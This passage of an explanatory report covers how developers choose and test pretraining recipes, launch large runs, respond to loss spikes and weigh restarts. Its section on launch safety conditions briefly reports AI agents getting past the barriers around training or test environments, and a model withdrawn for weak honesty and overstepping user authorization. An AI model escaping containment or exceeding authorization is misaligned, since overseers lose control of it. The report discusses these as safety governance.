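6. If the best setting moves steadily with size, choose one further along in that direction, and test it in the pilot run.

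This would take little compute compared with a flagship run. By the same rough measure as before, testing 20 mixtures on a 1-billion-parameter model with 100 billion tokens each would take about 0.4% of Beam's pretraining compute, or 0.8% with the second learning rate. Training three finalists at 6 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each would add about 2%, not counting any tuning.

A team should distrust its ranking of mixtures if a modest change in learning rate alters the order, or if the winner's lead is no larger than the difference between two seeds. It should also ignore any benchmark on which the small models score close to chance, and be suspicious if the winning mixture is also the most similar to the validation text.

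If the best setting is at the edge of the tested range, such as the strictest filter or the highest number of passes, the true optimum may lie beyond it, and the team should widen the range before trusting the result. The team should also be cautious when a fitted function recommends a mixture unlike any they have trained, because the function was fitted without data near that mixture and its highest prediction is probably too optimistic. They can check the prediction by training one small model on the recommended mixture.

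## Dividing a test budget among many candidates

The mixture procedure trains every candidate once and keeps about three for larger tests. A developer can also narrow the field more gradually, using a little compute on every candidate and more on each one that still looks good. Researchers have worked on this problem for over a decade, mostly to tune hyperparameters. They describe it as a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate recipe is a machine, and training it a little longer is a pull of its arm.

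*Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) describes how training differs from gambling. A gambler cares about the winnings along the way, while a developer cares only about how good the final choice is. A slot machine also pays out around a fixed average, so more pulls give a better estimate of that average. A partly trained model's loss is still falling toward its final value at an unknown speed, so its early losses are biased as well as noisy, and only more training removes the bias.

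Fidelity is how closely a cheap test resembles the full run. A developer can lower it in three ways, and each one distorts the comparison differently:

- Training on fewer tokens favors recipes that learn quickly at the start.
- Training a smaller model may favor settings that suit small networks.
- Using a smaller collection of text makes the model repeat it more often, unless the run gets shorter too.

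If a developer tests a candidate by training on fewer tokens, it may be able to continue that run later instead of starting again. It normally can't do this if it tests the candidate with a smaller model.

### Successive halving with 27 candidates

Suppose a developer has 27 candidate recipes and a full run of each takes 27 units of compute, so training them all in full would take 729 units. In successive halving, the developer trains every candidate briefly, drops the worst, trains the survivors for longer and repeats. Despite the name, researchers often keep a third of the candidates each time instead of half.

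| Round | Candidates | Units each | Cost if every run starts afresh | Cost if runs resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | | | 108 | 81 |

The search takes 15% of the compute needed to train all 27 candidates in full, or 11% if the developer can resume runs. With the same 108 units, the developer could instead train four candidates in full and leave 23 untested, or train all 27 for four units each and see only the first 15% of each run.

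The fourth round gives the developer a finished model but doesn't affect the choice, since only one candidate is left. If the search is only meant to pick a recipe for a much larger run, the round's 27 units would be better used to compare the last two or three candidates for longer.

### Why a short run is rarely the start of a long one

Resuming saves 27 units in this example, but it is often invalid in pretraining because of the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, and much of the improvement in loss comes then. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) points out that with linear and cosine schedules, the rate at each step depends on the total number of steps. A cosine schedule lowers the rate from its peak to near zero along half a cosine wave. After one unit, a run planned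 for one unit has a rate near zero, while a run planned for 27 units still has 99.7% of its peak rate, ignoring the initial warmup.

A developer that continues the finished one-unit run has to raise the learning rate again, which a planned long run would not do. It could instead give every candidate a 27-unit schedule and stop most of them early. The remaining runs can then continue on their original schedule, but the early comparisons are between models whose learning rate is still high, and the models may rank differently once the rate comes down.

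Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedules partly solve this problem. They hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end, often over the last 10%. The developer can save a checkpoint just before the decline, finish the short run to get its score, and return to the checkpoint if the candidate advances. In the example, this would take 83.7 units, close to the 81 that perfect resuming would take.

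However, the best peak rate still depends on the length of the run. *WSqD* (2026) tested six peak rates on runs of 15,000 to 60,000 steps and found that the best rate for a WSD schedule fell as the runs got longer. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues at Apple, 2025) proposes making the rate inversely proportional to the square root of the run's length. By that rule, a 27-unit run needs a rate about 5.2 times lower than a one-unit run. A developer that applies the rule has to train from scratch in each round, which uses the full 108 units.

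*Anytime Pretraining* (2026) tests learning-rate schedules that don't depend on the planned length of training. One keeps the learning rate constant and averages the model's parameters over training, so the averaged model can be scored at any point. On a 150-million-parameter model, this was competitive with cosine schedules at lengths from 1 to 16 times the Chinchilla study's recommendation. If the result holds for much larger models, developers could resume candidate runs without distorting the comparison.

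### How many candidates to start with

Successive halving leaves the developer to decide how many candidates to start with. Starting with many means dropping most of them on very little evidence. Starting with few may leave out the best one. In *Hyperband* (2016), Lisha Li, Jamieson and colleagues avoid the choice by running successive halving several times with different starting numbers. Their formula gives four versions for a full run of 27 units:

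| Starting candidates | Candidates and units each, round by round | Cost from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 27 for 1, 9 for 3, 3 for 9, 1 for 27 | 108 |
| 12 | 12 for 3, 4 for 9, 1 for 27 | 99 |
| 6 | 6 for 9, 2 for 27 | 108 |
| 4 | 4 for 27 | 108 |

The last version trains four candidates in full, which guards against misleading early results. In tests on a small image-recognition network, the second most aggressive of five versions did best, and Hyperband as a whole did nearly as well without anyone having to know beforehand which version to choose. On two of three larger image tasks, it was more than ten times faster than standard search methods. On the third, a method that combined early stopping with a statistical model of the settings beat it. The four versions above use 423 units, almost as much as 16 full runs, so Hyperband is practical only if a "full run" in the search still trains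 a small model.

Several later methods change how candidates enter the search or move up:

- ASHA removes the waiting. Liam Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, promote a candidate as soon as it is in the top third of those that have finished its round, and start a new one if none qualifies. They ran it on 500 machines at once. Some early promotions turn out to be wrong, roughly the square root of the number of candidates. That is about 100 out of 10,000, which hardly matters, but about 5 out of 27, when only 9 should move up. With a short list of expensive recipes, waiting for the round to finish may be better.
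- BOHB chooses candidates more cleverly. Falkner, Klein and Hutter (2018), in *BOHB*, kept Hyperband's rounds but replaced most of its random candidates with settings that resemble earlier good ones. To avoid being misled by cheap tests, they base this on the longest runs for which they have enough results. With six hyperparameters, "enough" means nine results. A single pass through the 27-candidate example has nine results at 3 units and only three at 9 units, so a developer with few long runs gets little of this protection.
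- Freeze-thaw methods drop the fixed rounds. They come from Swersky, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*. The developer trains one candidate for one more unit, pauses it, predicts how every paused candidate's curve would continue, and then chooses which one to resume. A candidate that fell behind can come back if the others level off.
- FT-PFN makes those predictions quickly. It is a prior-fitted network, a transformer trained in advance to extend learning curves. *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) uses it in place of a statistical model that has to be refitted after every step. It handles at most 10 hyperparameters, and its developers regard language-model pretraining as a remaining challenge.

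Freeze-thaw methods depend on resuming more than any other kind, so they suffer most from the problem with learning-rate schedules.

Some settings, such as model size, improve the score simply by using more compute, so a search for the best score drifts toward the candidates that use the most. The AI company Imbue designed its search method, CARBS, to account for this. *Tune As You Scale* (2023) describes how CARBS looks for the best score at each level of compute and tries new settings close to the best ones found so far. The search also produces a scaling law, but the developers of CARBS still call rigorous manual scaling studies the best basis for confidence when extrapolating to larger sizes.

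### What the guarantees assume

Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that successive halving finds the best candidate if the budget is large enough. The proof assumes that each candidate's loss settles toward a final value and that its distance from that value stays within a limit that shrinks as training continues. Two candidates are certain to be ranked correctly once each one's loss differs from its final value by less than half the gap between the two final values.

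That condition is hard to meet in pretraining. Suppose the reducible loss at the end of a run is 1.0 and falls as the −0.10 power of training length, like recipe A's in the earlier rank-reversal example. If two candidates' final losses differ by 0.02, each has to be within 0.01 of its final loss, which happens only after about 90% of the run. Real comparisons often identify the better candidate much earlier because the two curves fall together, but the guarantee doesn't cover those cases.

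The developer also doesn't know how quickly the limits shrink. Jamieson and Talwalkar therefore concluded that, under their assumptions, nobody can verify that the chosen candidate is the best, or even close to it. They could only show that successive halving never does much worse than dividing the budget equally.

The advantage of successive halving also depends on having many candidates. In one of their examples, where the final losses are evenly spaced, dividing the budget equally among n candidates requires a total that grows as n², while successive halving requires one that grows as 4n log₂ n. Successive halving needs about 1/25 as much budget with 1,000 candidates, but about 70% as much with 27.

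### How the search drops the wrong candidate

Successive halving works well when short runs rank candidates much as long ones do. *PriorBand* (2023) counts a tuning problem as favorable if the ranking at 10% of the full budget has a correlation of at least 0.8 with the final ranking. In Wang and colleagues' data-selection experiments, the small models' rankings fell short of that correlation at standard learning rates, although these models differed from the large model in size as well as training length.

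Crossing curves are one reason for a poor correlation. In the rank-reversal example, recipe B starts 3% behind A and overtakes it at 19 units. In a 27-unit search, B would be 1.9% behind after 3 units and 0.8% behind after 9. If only one of them could continue, the developer would drop B, even though it would have finished 0.3% ahead. That gap is small because curves that cross late in a run are still close together at its end. It could be much larger in a flagship run hundreds of times longer than the longest run in the search.

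*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how common such problems are by training 28 standard machine-learning methods on up to 265 tabular datasets. About 14% of the learning curves were badly behaved, for example getting worse with more data. For simple neural networks, the figure was 28%. Crossing curves also made it harder for successive halving to pick the right method. These were small models of tabular data, so neither percentage is an estimate for language models.

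Some changes show their value only late in training. One example is lengthening warmup, the opening stretch in which the learning rate climbs to its peak. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) found that at high peak rates, the longer training continues, the longer the best warmup is. A search that compares candidates after a few percent of the run would therefore tend to choose too short a warmup. *Is One Epoch All You Need For Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2023) calls this short-horizon bias.

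Noise does more harm in a search with several rounds because the best candidate has to survive all of them. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each of three rounds, its chance of winning is 73%. The developer can keep more candidates after each round, repeat the closest comparisons with new seeds, or treat candidates within the noise as tied.

The greatest difficulty is that the flagship run can't be part of the search. Suppose a developer sets aside 30% of the flagship's compute for testing and divides it equally among four rounds. The 27 starting candidates would each get 0.28% of the flagship's compute, the next nine 0.83%, the next three 2.5%, and the last one 7.5%. The developer would never compare candidates at more than 2.5% of the flagship's compute, so even the final comparison would be a low-fidelity test.

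### Recent uses in pretraining

One way around this is to search thoroughly at a tiny scale and transfer the result. In the Apple study, Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned learning rates and other settings on a 50-million-parameter model with 1.6 billion training tokens, using an evolutionary search that repeatedly varies the best settings found so far. Some searches allowed different settings for 13 types of component within the network. At the small scale, a model with the best single group of settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match one with the best separate settings. When the team transferred both sets of settings, without further tuning, to a run with about 600 times the compute, the advantage fell to 1.32 times. The small-scale search therefore overstated the gain, though it was still large for a flagship run.

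Off-the-shelf search methods did poorly in the same study. Small changes in some settings made training diverge, so random search wasted most of its runs, and standard Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results to choose the next test, also struggled. *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-Optimizing LLM Training Configurations* (2026) reports that methods combining short and long runs did worse than its own approach for fine-tuning language models. It attributes this to the usual statistical model, a Gaussian process, which is often too simple to capture how short and long runs relate.

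Other researchers use the search to choose which runs to include in a scaling law. Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, note that the usual method trains a full grid of model sizes, token counts and hyperparameters, then keeps only the lowest loss at each level of compute. They start with the runs that need the least compute, gradually allow larger ones, and use a statistical model to predict the results of runs they skip. They report closely matching the full grid with 10 to 100 times less compute.

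With 1% of the grid's compute, Jha and colleagues' forecasts of loss at 10^29 FLOP differed from the full grid's by 1.6% on average, with wide variation between attempts. This difference is larger than the gap that helped decide the Kimi Linear architecture. With 5% of the compute, it was 0.36%. Jha and colleagues simulated their method on experiments that others had already completed, and they say the real test will be a new large collection of runs. The full grid's forecast, which they used for comparison, may also be wrong.

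A clear recent example of successive halving in pretraining comes from a much smaller project. *Faynt* (2026) describes models that play the video game Super Smash Bros. Melee. The team started with 16 recipes for a 75-million-parameter model and halved the number after each round. The surviving runs kept their optimizer and schedule states. If each round trained every remaining model for the same amount, the search took 31 stretches of training instead of the 80 needed to train all 16 to the end.

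The search was worth running because the best learning rate it found was half the one the team had transferred from earlier tuning. That was the lowest rate tested, so an even lower one might have been better. For a 10-million-parameter model, the last two recipes differed in loss by only about 0.0005 and their ranking changed repeatedly, so the team kept both.

*Predictable Scaling* (2026) uses a simpler rule for models that predict which advertisements people will click: train every candidate and the baseline once at low fidelity, with the fidelity chosen so that all the runs fit the budget. With 19 candidates, one baseline and a budget of one full run, each small run could use 5% of a full run's compute. This cut the compute needed by 79% to 88%. On one model, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was about 0.8 for 14 changes, and the ranking was perfect for the six whose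 effects were larger than the difference between two identical runs. Six changes are a small sample, but the result supports using small runs to find large effects, not to rank changes whose effects are close.

Researchers are starting to apply similar methods to reinforcement learning, where each trial also takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches with a smaller model from the same family and varies how long it trains. It reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between the small and large models across five configurations. This means the two rankings differ only by one swap of neighboring configurations, but with only five configurations, a random ordering would agree at least this closely about 4% of the time.

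### What developers report doing

In most published accounts of large language models, people make these choices. The ladders at Hugging Face, Microsoft AI and Reflection resemble successive halving in that weak candidates get only small tests while strong ones go on to larger tests, but none of the three companies describes using an algorithm to decide which runs to stop. The largest companies publish very little about their experiments, so they may be using such algorithms without saying so.

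There are good reasons to rely on judgment here. Successive halving picks one winner from a set of alternatives, so it suits questions with one answer, such as the learning rate or the data mixture. It does not suit a list of twenty compatible improvements, which a flagship recipe could adopt together. An engineer may also know that a certain optimizer usually looks bad early in training, and can keep it in the search when a fixed rule would drop it. But the same engineer can keep testing a favorite idea for too long, and without a rule set beforehand, nobody can tell good judgment from favoritism until the money is spent.

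## Launching the full run and intervening while it trains

After settling on a recipe, a developer has to decide whether the run is ready to start. For the next few months it has to decide, often within hours, whether an odd reading is noise or a reason to intervene. A few teams have published logs of how they handled both decisions. During 2026, safety conditions also became part of the decision to launch, and two of the largest developers held back runs because of them.

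### What has to be final before the first step

Like the architecture, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the parameters' random starting values have to be right at launch, but a developer can choose much of the data later. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 in three stages: about 8 trillion tokens of general text, 2 trillion with better-filtered code and math, and 1.1 trillion with reasoning data added while the learning rate came down. To choose the later mixtures, the team took the main run's checkpoint at around 7 trillion tokens and trained it for another 50 billion tokens on each candidate, including one that was 40% the existing mixture and 60% a new math dataset.

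Each of these tests took about 0.5% of the run's tokens. They used the real model at nearly the right stage of training, so the team did not have to worry about whether results from a smaller model would carry over. No test before launch has that advantage, so developers have good reason to leave the later mixtures open, and deciding them during training does not delay the run. The SmolLM3 team had done this with less planning on its previous model, SmolLM2. When math and code scores fell behind target during that run, the team built two new datasets and added them mid-run.

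### Which known faults to launch with

A developer that reserves a cluster pays for it whether or not the chips are training. The 384 H100s that trained SmolLM3 would cost about $18,000 a day at 2024 cloud prices. A $500 million run that lasts 100 days costs $5 million a day.

These figures suggest a rough criterion: the developer should launch with a known fault if delaying the run to repair it would cost more than the fault itself. For example, a fault that wastes 2% of the $500 million run costs $10 million, while leaving the cluster idle for three days to repair it costs $15 million. The case for launching is stronger if engineers can make the repair while the model trains. The criterion doesn't apply to damage that a later repair can't undo, such as bad starting values or private data in the training text, which can justify a much longer delay.

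Every team accepts some hardware failures. While Meta trained OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model, on about a thousand chips in 2021 and 2022, failures forced its engineers to stop and resume the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. The training run for BLOOM, an open model of similar size from 2022, used 384 chips, and one or two failed in a typical week. The team saved a checkpoint every three hours, so each crash lost an hour and a half of training on average. At that rate, two crashes a week would waste less than 2% of training time.

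SmolLM3's team had a bigger problem because each replacement machine needed its own copy of 24 terabytes of training data, which took an hour and a half to transfer. The team kept a spare machine with the data already loaded. A spare adds about 2% to a 48-machine cluster, and without one, each failure would lose 0.9% of a week. At that rate, a spare saves more machine time than it uses only if there are at least three failures a week, but the team also used this one for evaluations and development jobs when training didn't need it.

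### Why SmolLM3 took three launches

SmolLM3 had passed its ablations, but the cluster's throughput collapsed within hours of launch. The team identified three differences from the tests: a larger dataset, many more planned steps, and sustained load on the hardware.

Part of the slowdown came from the shared storage system, which had run short of space and was moving pieces of the training data to slower remote storage during the run. After the team copied the data onto each machine, the speed still dropped at intervals. The drops also occurred on every machine the team tested alone, which ruled out a hardware fault. They shrank when the team cut the planned run from about 3 million steps to 32,000, because the software that feeds text to the model was building an index that grew with the number of steps.

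A test on one machine with the real step count would have found this fault before the launch, using almost no compute. The team had shortened its tests to save compute, which removed the condition that triggered it.

The team replaced that software with an older version it trusted, and the loss became noisier. The older version read long files straight through, so a single poor-quality code file could fill an entire batch. The clean solution was to change how the program read the data, but the reservation was already running, so the team shuffled the data in advance, which took about an hour, and launched again. Hugging Face warns that taking too many shortcuts like this will leave a team with a system it can't maintain.

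The second launch ran smoothly for two days, but evaluations at around 1 trillion tokens then showed a fault serious enough that the team restarted from scratch.

### Safety conditions for the launch

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model that reached its "Critical" threshold of dangerous capability. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller-scale training to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that one reason was early evidence about the upcoming Astra model, which might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The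 large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, but the company paused training on its most capable models again in September. These holds followed incidents in which AI agents got past the barriers around their training or test environments.

Using smaller runs to check behavior before a large one is a de-risking ladder with a different criterion for passing. The company does not appear to have published figures on how well results from the smaller runs hold at full size.

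OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls this an aspiration and concedes that such arguments are harder to make about AI models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only the RL stage. Their recommendations include tracking whether a model recognizes that it is being tested and setting levels of this awareness at which the run may not proceed.

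According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also call for several senior managers to review the safety case, including a head of research or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically.

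Under the *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for deployment, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Giving each reviewer a veto makes a run easier to stop. If three reviewers judge independently and each would wrongly block a safe run 10% of the time, at least one will block it 27% of the time. If each would overlook a serious danger 30% of the time, all three will overlook it less than 3% of the time. Reviewers who work together and read the same document are not independent, so all three would probably overlook a danger more often than that.

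By November, OpenAI had extended the idea beyond RL. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before release. It also commits the company to training frontier models without live internet access.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model's parameters and better alignment, meaning how closely a model's behavior follows what its developers intend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that small-scale research continues during the delay, and that the company will postpone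 the start again if the improvements are not good enough in January.

Mathur reports that Anthropic now assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before including them in training. This is the change that most affects the choice of what to scale. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. A new architecture could pass every test of loss and speed and still be left out of the flagship run because it makes the model's reasoning harder to follow.

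Neither company has published a score that a run must reach, and each judges for itself whether it has met its conditions. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the skeptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It also found the delay among the investor risks in Anthropic's October filing for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal liability. It concludes that something probably did move, but outsiders can't check the dates. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable but argues for legislation on frontier training. As Mathur describes the proposal, regulators could block a training run whose risks they considered unacceptable.

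It is hard to judge how much the delay matters. Amodei considers six weeks substantial when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Tech Trenches counters that Anthropic's commercial releases arrived on schedule in September and November. Anthropic can also use its chips for other work in the meantime, and if algorithms improve as fast as Epoch AI estimates, the same chips could do the equivalent of about 13% more training after six weeks.

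### What a team watches during the run

The training loss is the most visible signal. It varies from batch to batch, so teams look at its trend.

The gradient norm is a more direct sign of trouble. The gradient contains one number per parameter, giving how steeply the loss changes with that parameter, and its norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers. A sudden rise means the optimizer is about to receive an unusually large gradient. Most teams reduce the damage with gradient clipping, which scales the whole gradient down whenever its norm exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient with a norm of 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size.

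Without gradient clipping, one bad batch can do lasting harm. Adam moves each parameter in proportion to a running average of its gradient, divided by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. At the usual settings, the newest step gets a weight of 10% in the first average and 0.1% in the second. Suppose a parameter's gradient is normally 1, and one batch produces 100. The two averages jump from 1 to about 10.9 and 11, so the parameter moves 3.3 times as far as usual. It keeps moving too far for about 14 more steps. Then it moves too little, because the average of squares decays slowly, and after 1,000 steps it still moves less than half as far as usual. If clipping had cut the bad gradient to 2, the first step would have been about 10% too long.

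Signals from individual layers can reveal a fault that an average hides. Two layers of the 801-30B model, for example, were badly unbalanced while the overall figure looked normal. Meta's engineers found that when OPT-175B's loss diverged, the last layer's outputs grew sharply and the loss scale collapsed toward zero. OPT-175B trained with 16-bit numbers, which can't represent very small values, so the software multiplied the loss by this scale and reduced the scale whenever a calculation overflowed.

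Scores on held-out tests take longer to compute but can show faults that the loss does not. SmolLM3's loss was falling and its benchmark scores were rising when its team discovered a serious fault. The team noticed only because it compared SmolLM3 with saved checkpoints from SmolLM2, a smaller model with a similar recipe that had done better at the same point in training. Hugging Face recommends starting these evaluations early and asking the makers of comparable open models for their intermediate checkpoints.

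Frequent checks on many signals produce false alarms even when a run is healthy. Suppose a team checks one signal in each of 48 layers every hour for 100 days, and sounds an alarm whenever a reading is more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the team will get about 155 false alarms. Teams therefore look for several signals that become abnormal together and stay that way.

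In a harmless spike, the loss and gradient norm jump together, then return to their earlier trends. If the run is diverging, the loss settles at a higher level or keeps climbing, and the gradients or layer outputs keep growing. The two can look identical for the first few minutes.

### Responses, from the cheapest to the most expensive

Waiting risks less compute than any other response to a loss spike. BLOOM's loss spiked once during its main run and recovered quickly without much intervention. Waiting three hours to see whether a spike passes takes about 0.1% of a 100-day run, and if the loss recovers, no training time is wasted. If it doesn't, the team returns to an earlier checkpoint, and those three hours are most of the training time it wastes.

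If the spike persists, the team can skip the data that came with it. Google did this in 2022 with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. It restarted training from about 100 steps before each spike and left out a few hundred batches, and the spikes did not recur in the same way. But the same batches caused no spikes when Google trained on them from a different, earlier checkpoint, so the data alone was not the cause. Some teams automate a version of this skipping by discarding any update whose loss or gradient norm is far above its recent average.

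When a fault keeps coming back, a team can change a training setting. Meta's team lowered OPT-175B's learning rate several times after the loss diverged, and early in the run it cut the gradient clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3. It also tried a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and the team switched back. Lowering the learning rate may slow learning for the rest of the run, and the team can't tell how well the model would have done at the higher rate.

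A rollback returns the run to an earlier checkpoint and discards the training since then. The checkpoint has to predate the fault, which may already be present in one saved just before the loss rises. Meta's engineers chose checkpoints at which the loss scale was still healthy and after which the last layer's outputs shrank instead of growing. Teams usually change a setting when they roll back, since repeating the steps unchanged may lead to the same divergence.

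When post-training goes wrong, the checkpoint to return to is often the base model. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on tests of honesty and of staying within what users had authorized. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hoped to use the same base model for further RL runs, so it would lose the RL training but keep the pretraining. A rollback like this is complete only if nothing else depends on the discarded model. ITHome reports that the September guidelines recommend that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, and remove its influence.

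Changing the architecture partway through a run is rare, but Marin, an open research project that publishes its experiments as they happen, did it with a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. The loss kept spiking, and discarding outlier updates and limiting their size didn't fix it. Marin added a step that normalizes some of the values inside the attention layers, which keeps them from growing too large, and continued training from the existing parameters. The loss jumped and then came back down, and the severe spikes stopped. This worked because the new network could reuse nearly all of the old one's parameters.

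### When to restart, and when to stop

Let C be the cost of the full run, f the fraction already done, and D the cost of the delay. Finishing the current run costs another (1 − f)C. Starting again costs C + D. The developer should therefore restart only if it expects the new model to be worth more than the old one by at least

fC + D

The money already spent is sunk, so it appears in neither option. The term fC is the cost of repeating the training done so far. If the fault entered the run partway through, at fraction g, the developer can go back to a checkpoint from just before it, and the cost falls to (f − g)C + D. The developer needs a full restart only if the fault was there from the start.

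SmolLM3 was too big for one chip's memory, so the team split each layer across two chips, a method called tensor parallelism. Both halves mistakenly used the same random seed, so their starting values were correlated. SmolLM2 fit on one chip and never had this problem. SmolLM3's ablations did use tensor parallelism, but their results made sense, probably because both models in each comparison had the same fault, so comparing them couldn't reveal it.

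The team tested its suspicion by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without tensor parallelism, and the split version had a consistently higher loss. Within a day of noticing the poor scores, the team had found the cause and changed the code to give each half its own seed.

The run had processed about 1 trillion of its 11 trillion tokens, so f was about 1/11. The full run took 276,480 GPU-hours, so fC was about 25,000. One lost day on 384 chips adds about 9,000, for a total near 34,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $70,000 at 2024 prices. The team expected the faulty model to end up about as good as the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 despite taking almost twice as much compute to train. If we value the improvement at the extra compute needed to train a 3-billion-parameter model instead of a 1.7-billion-parameter one, it is worth about 120,000 GPU-hours. That is well above 34,000, so restarting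 was clearly right, though it would not have been at every stage of the run.

| Tokens trained when the team finds the fault | Fraction done | Cost of restarting (GPU-hours) | Gain from restarting, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 9% | 34,000 | 85,000 |
| 3 trillion | 27% | 85,000 | 35,000 |
| 4.4 trillion | 40% | 120,000 | 0 |
| 8 trillion | 73% | 210,000 | −90,000 |

If the team had found the fault more than about 4.4 trillion tokens into training, it would have done better to finish the flawed model than to restart. That threshold depends on a crude estimate of what the improvement was worth, but the early evaluations were valuable because they revealed the fault while a restart would still waste little compute.

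The calculation is harder when the developer isn't sure what went wrong. Suppose a $500 million run is 30% done. Restarting would mean repeating $150 million of training, and the delay would cost another $50 million. Fixing the problem would add $300 million to the model's value if the team's diagnosis is right, but the team is only 60% confident in that diagnosis. The expected gain is $180 million, less than the $200 million cost of restarting, so the team should carry on. If a test could show for certain whether the diagnosis was right, the team would restart in 60% of cases and come out $100 million ahead each time, so the test is worth up to $60 million. Small experiments like the one on the 1.7-billion-parameter model are therefore worth running even when they cost more than ordinary ablations.

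The main run should usually keep training in the meantime. The reserved chips cost as much idle as in use, so continuing wastes no extra money if the diagnosis is right and avoids a delay if it is wrong. The exceptions are when the tests need those chips or when continuing the run would be unsafe. In the second case, an automatic pause makes sense even though it will sometimes interrupt a healthy run.

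A developer should stop a run if the finished model would be worth less than the remaining cost, (1 − f)C, and no rollback or restart would be worth its cost either. When a $500 million run is 80% complete, finishing it costs another $100 million. A model worth $150 million justifies that spending, even though the project as a whole loses $350 million. Stopping therefore makes the most sense early in a run, although the evidence that the model will disappoint is weakest then.

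## Runs that failed, restarted or disappointed, and what they cost

SmolLM3's restart cost roughly $70,000, and its team published an account of what went wrong. A failed run at one of the largest companies can cost thousands of times as much, and outsiders usually learn of it from leaks or interviews, or when the company never releases a model it promised.

Bad outcomes fall into four kinds, and a different test guards against each.

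| Outcome | What the developer sees | Earlier test most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The run breaks | Crashes, a diverging loss, or speed far below plan | A run at full size on the real cluster, long enough to meet rare faults |
| The run contains a silent error | A loss that falls and looks normal | Unit tests with known answers, and early comparison with an older model's checkpoints |
| The model finishes below its forecast | A final loss or score worse than predicted | A scaling sweep of the whole recipe, with well-tuned baselines |
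| The model meets its forecast but isn't worth using | Better scores, but too few users willing to pay for them | An estimate of the cost per answer and of what the predicted gain is worth |

One run can have several of these problems. A silent error may cause a model to finish below its forecast, and the developer may never find the error.

### Errors that a falling loss can hide

*Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's write-up of a conversation with an unnamed person about why runs fail. His claims about particular companies are hearsay, but anyone can check the two mechanisms he describes.

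Numerical precision is one source of trouble. Each chip calculates part of the gradient, and the software then adds the parts together. According to the notes, GPT-4's training went badly at first because the software did these sums in a 16-bit format. The gaps between the numbers this format can represent widen as the numbers grow. It can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but the next one is 2,050. A program that adds 1 ten thousand times gets stuck at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down, and ends with about a fifth of the true total. (The notes put the sticking point at 1,024, which is too low.) These errors all go the same way, so they don't partly cancel as random errors would. A unit test that adds ten thousand ones would catch the fault in under a second.

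The other mechanism leaks information from later text. Most mixture-of-experts models send each token to the experts that suit it best. In expert-choice routing, each expert instead picks the tokens that suit it best from the whole batch, which keeps the load even. But whether an expert picks a particular token then depends partly on the tokens after it. Those later tokens are available during training but not when the finished model is writing, so the model trains with information it won't have in use. Patel passes on a rumor that this is why Meta's Llama 4 disappointed, and a claim that a related fault affected Google's Gemini 2 Pro. He admits that he doesn't fully understand why such a small leak should matter so much.

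A developer can test for leaks by changing the last word of a passage and checking whether the model's predictions for earlier words change. This needs only a tiny model running the real code.

### How OpenAI built GPT-4.5

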